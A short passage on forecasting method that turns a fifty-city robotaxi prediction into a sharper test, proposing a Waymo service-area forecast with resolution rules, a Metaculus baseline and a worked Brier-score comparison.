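Brooks's fifty-city prediction for robotaxis needs only a few changes to become a good test. As it stands, it will very probably hold, and informed rivals would agree, so a lower number would reveal more. At the growth rate of the past year, Waymo would have 34 to 45 service areas by late 2027. If it only adds as many areas as it did in that year, it will have 21 to 25. A skeptic who expects the slower path could write:

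> On 31 December 2027, Waymo will offer driverless rides to the public in fewer than 30 US service areas. The probability is 70 per cent. An area counts if Waymo's website lists it and any adult there can book and pay for a ride without joining a waiting list. Each area counts once, however many cities it covers. No employee may be in the car or following it, but remote assistance is allowed. Metaculus will resolve a question with this wording, and the author will accept the result. The baseline is the median forecast on that question one week after it opens.

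The 70 per cent figure is only an example. If the Metaculus median were 50 per cent, the crowd would score 0.25 either way, while the skeptic would score 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong. Both might give the original fifty-city prediction a 95 per cent chance, and their scores would then be the same whatever Waymo did.
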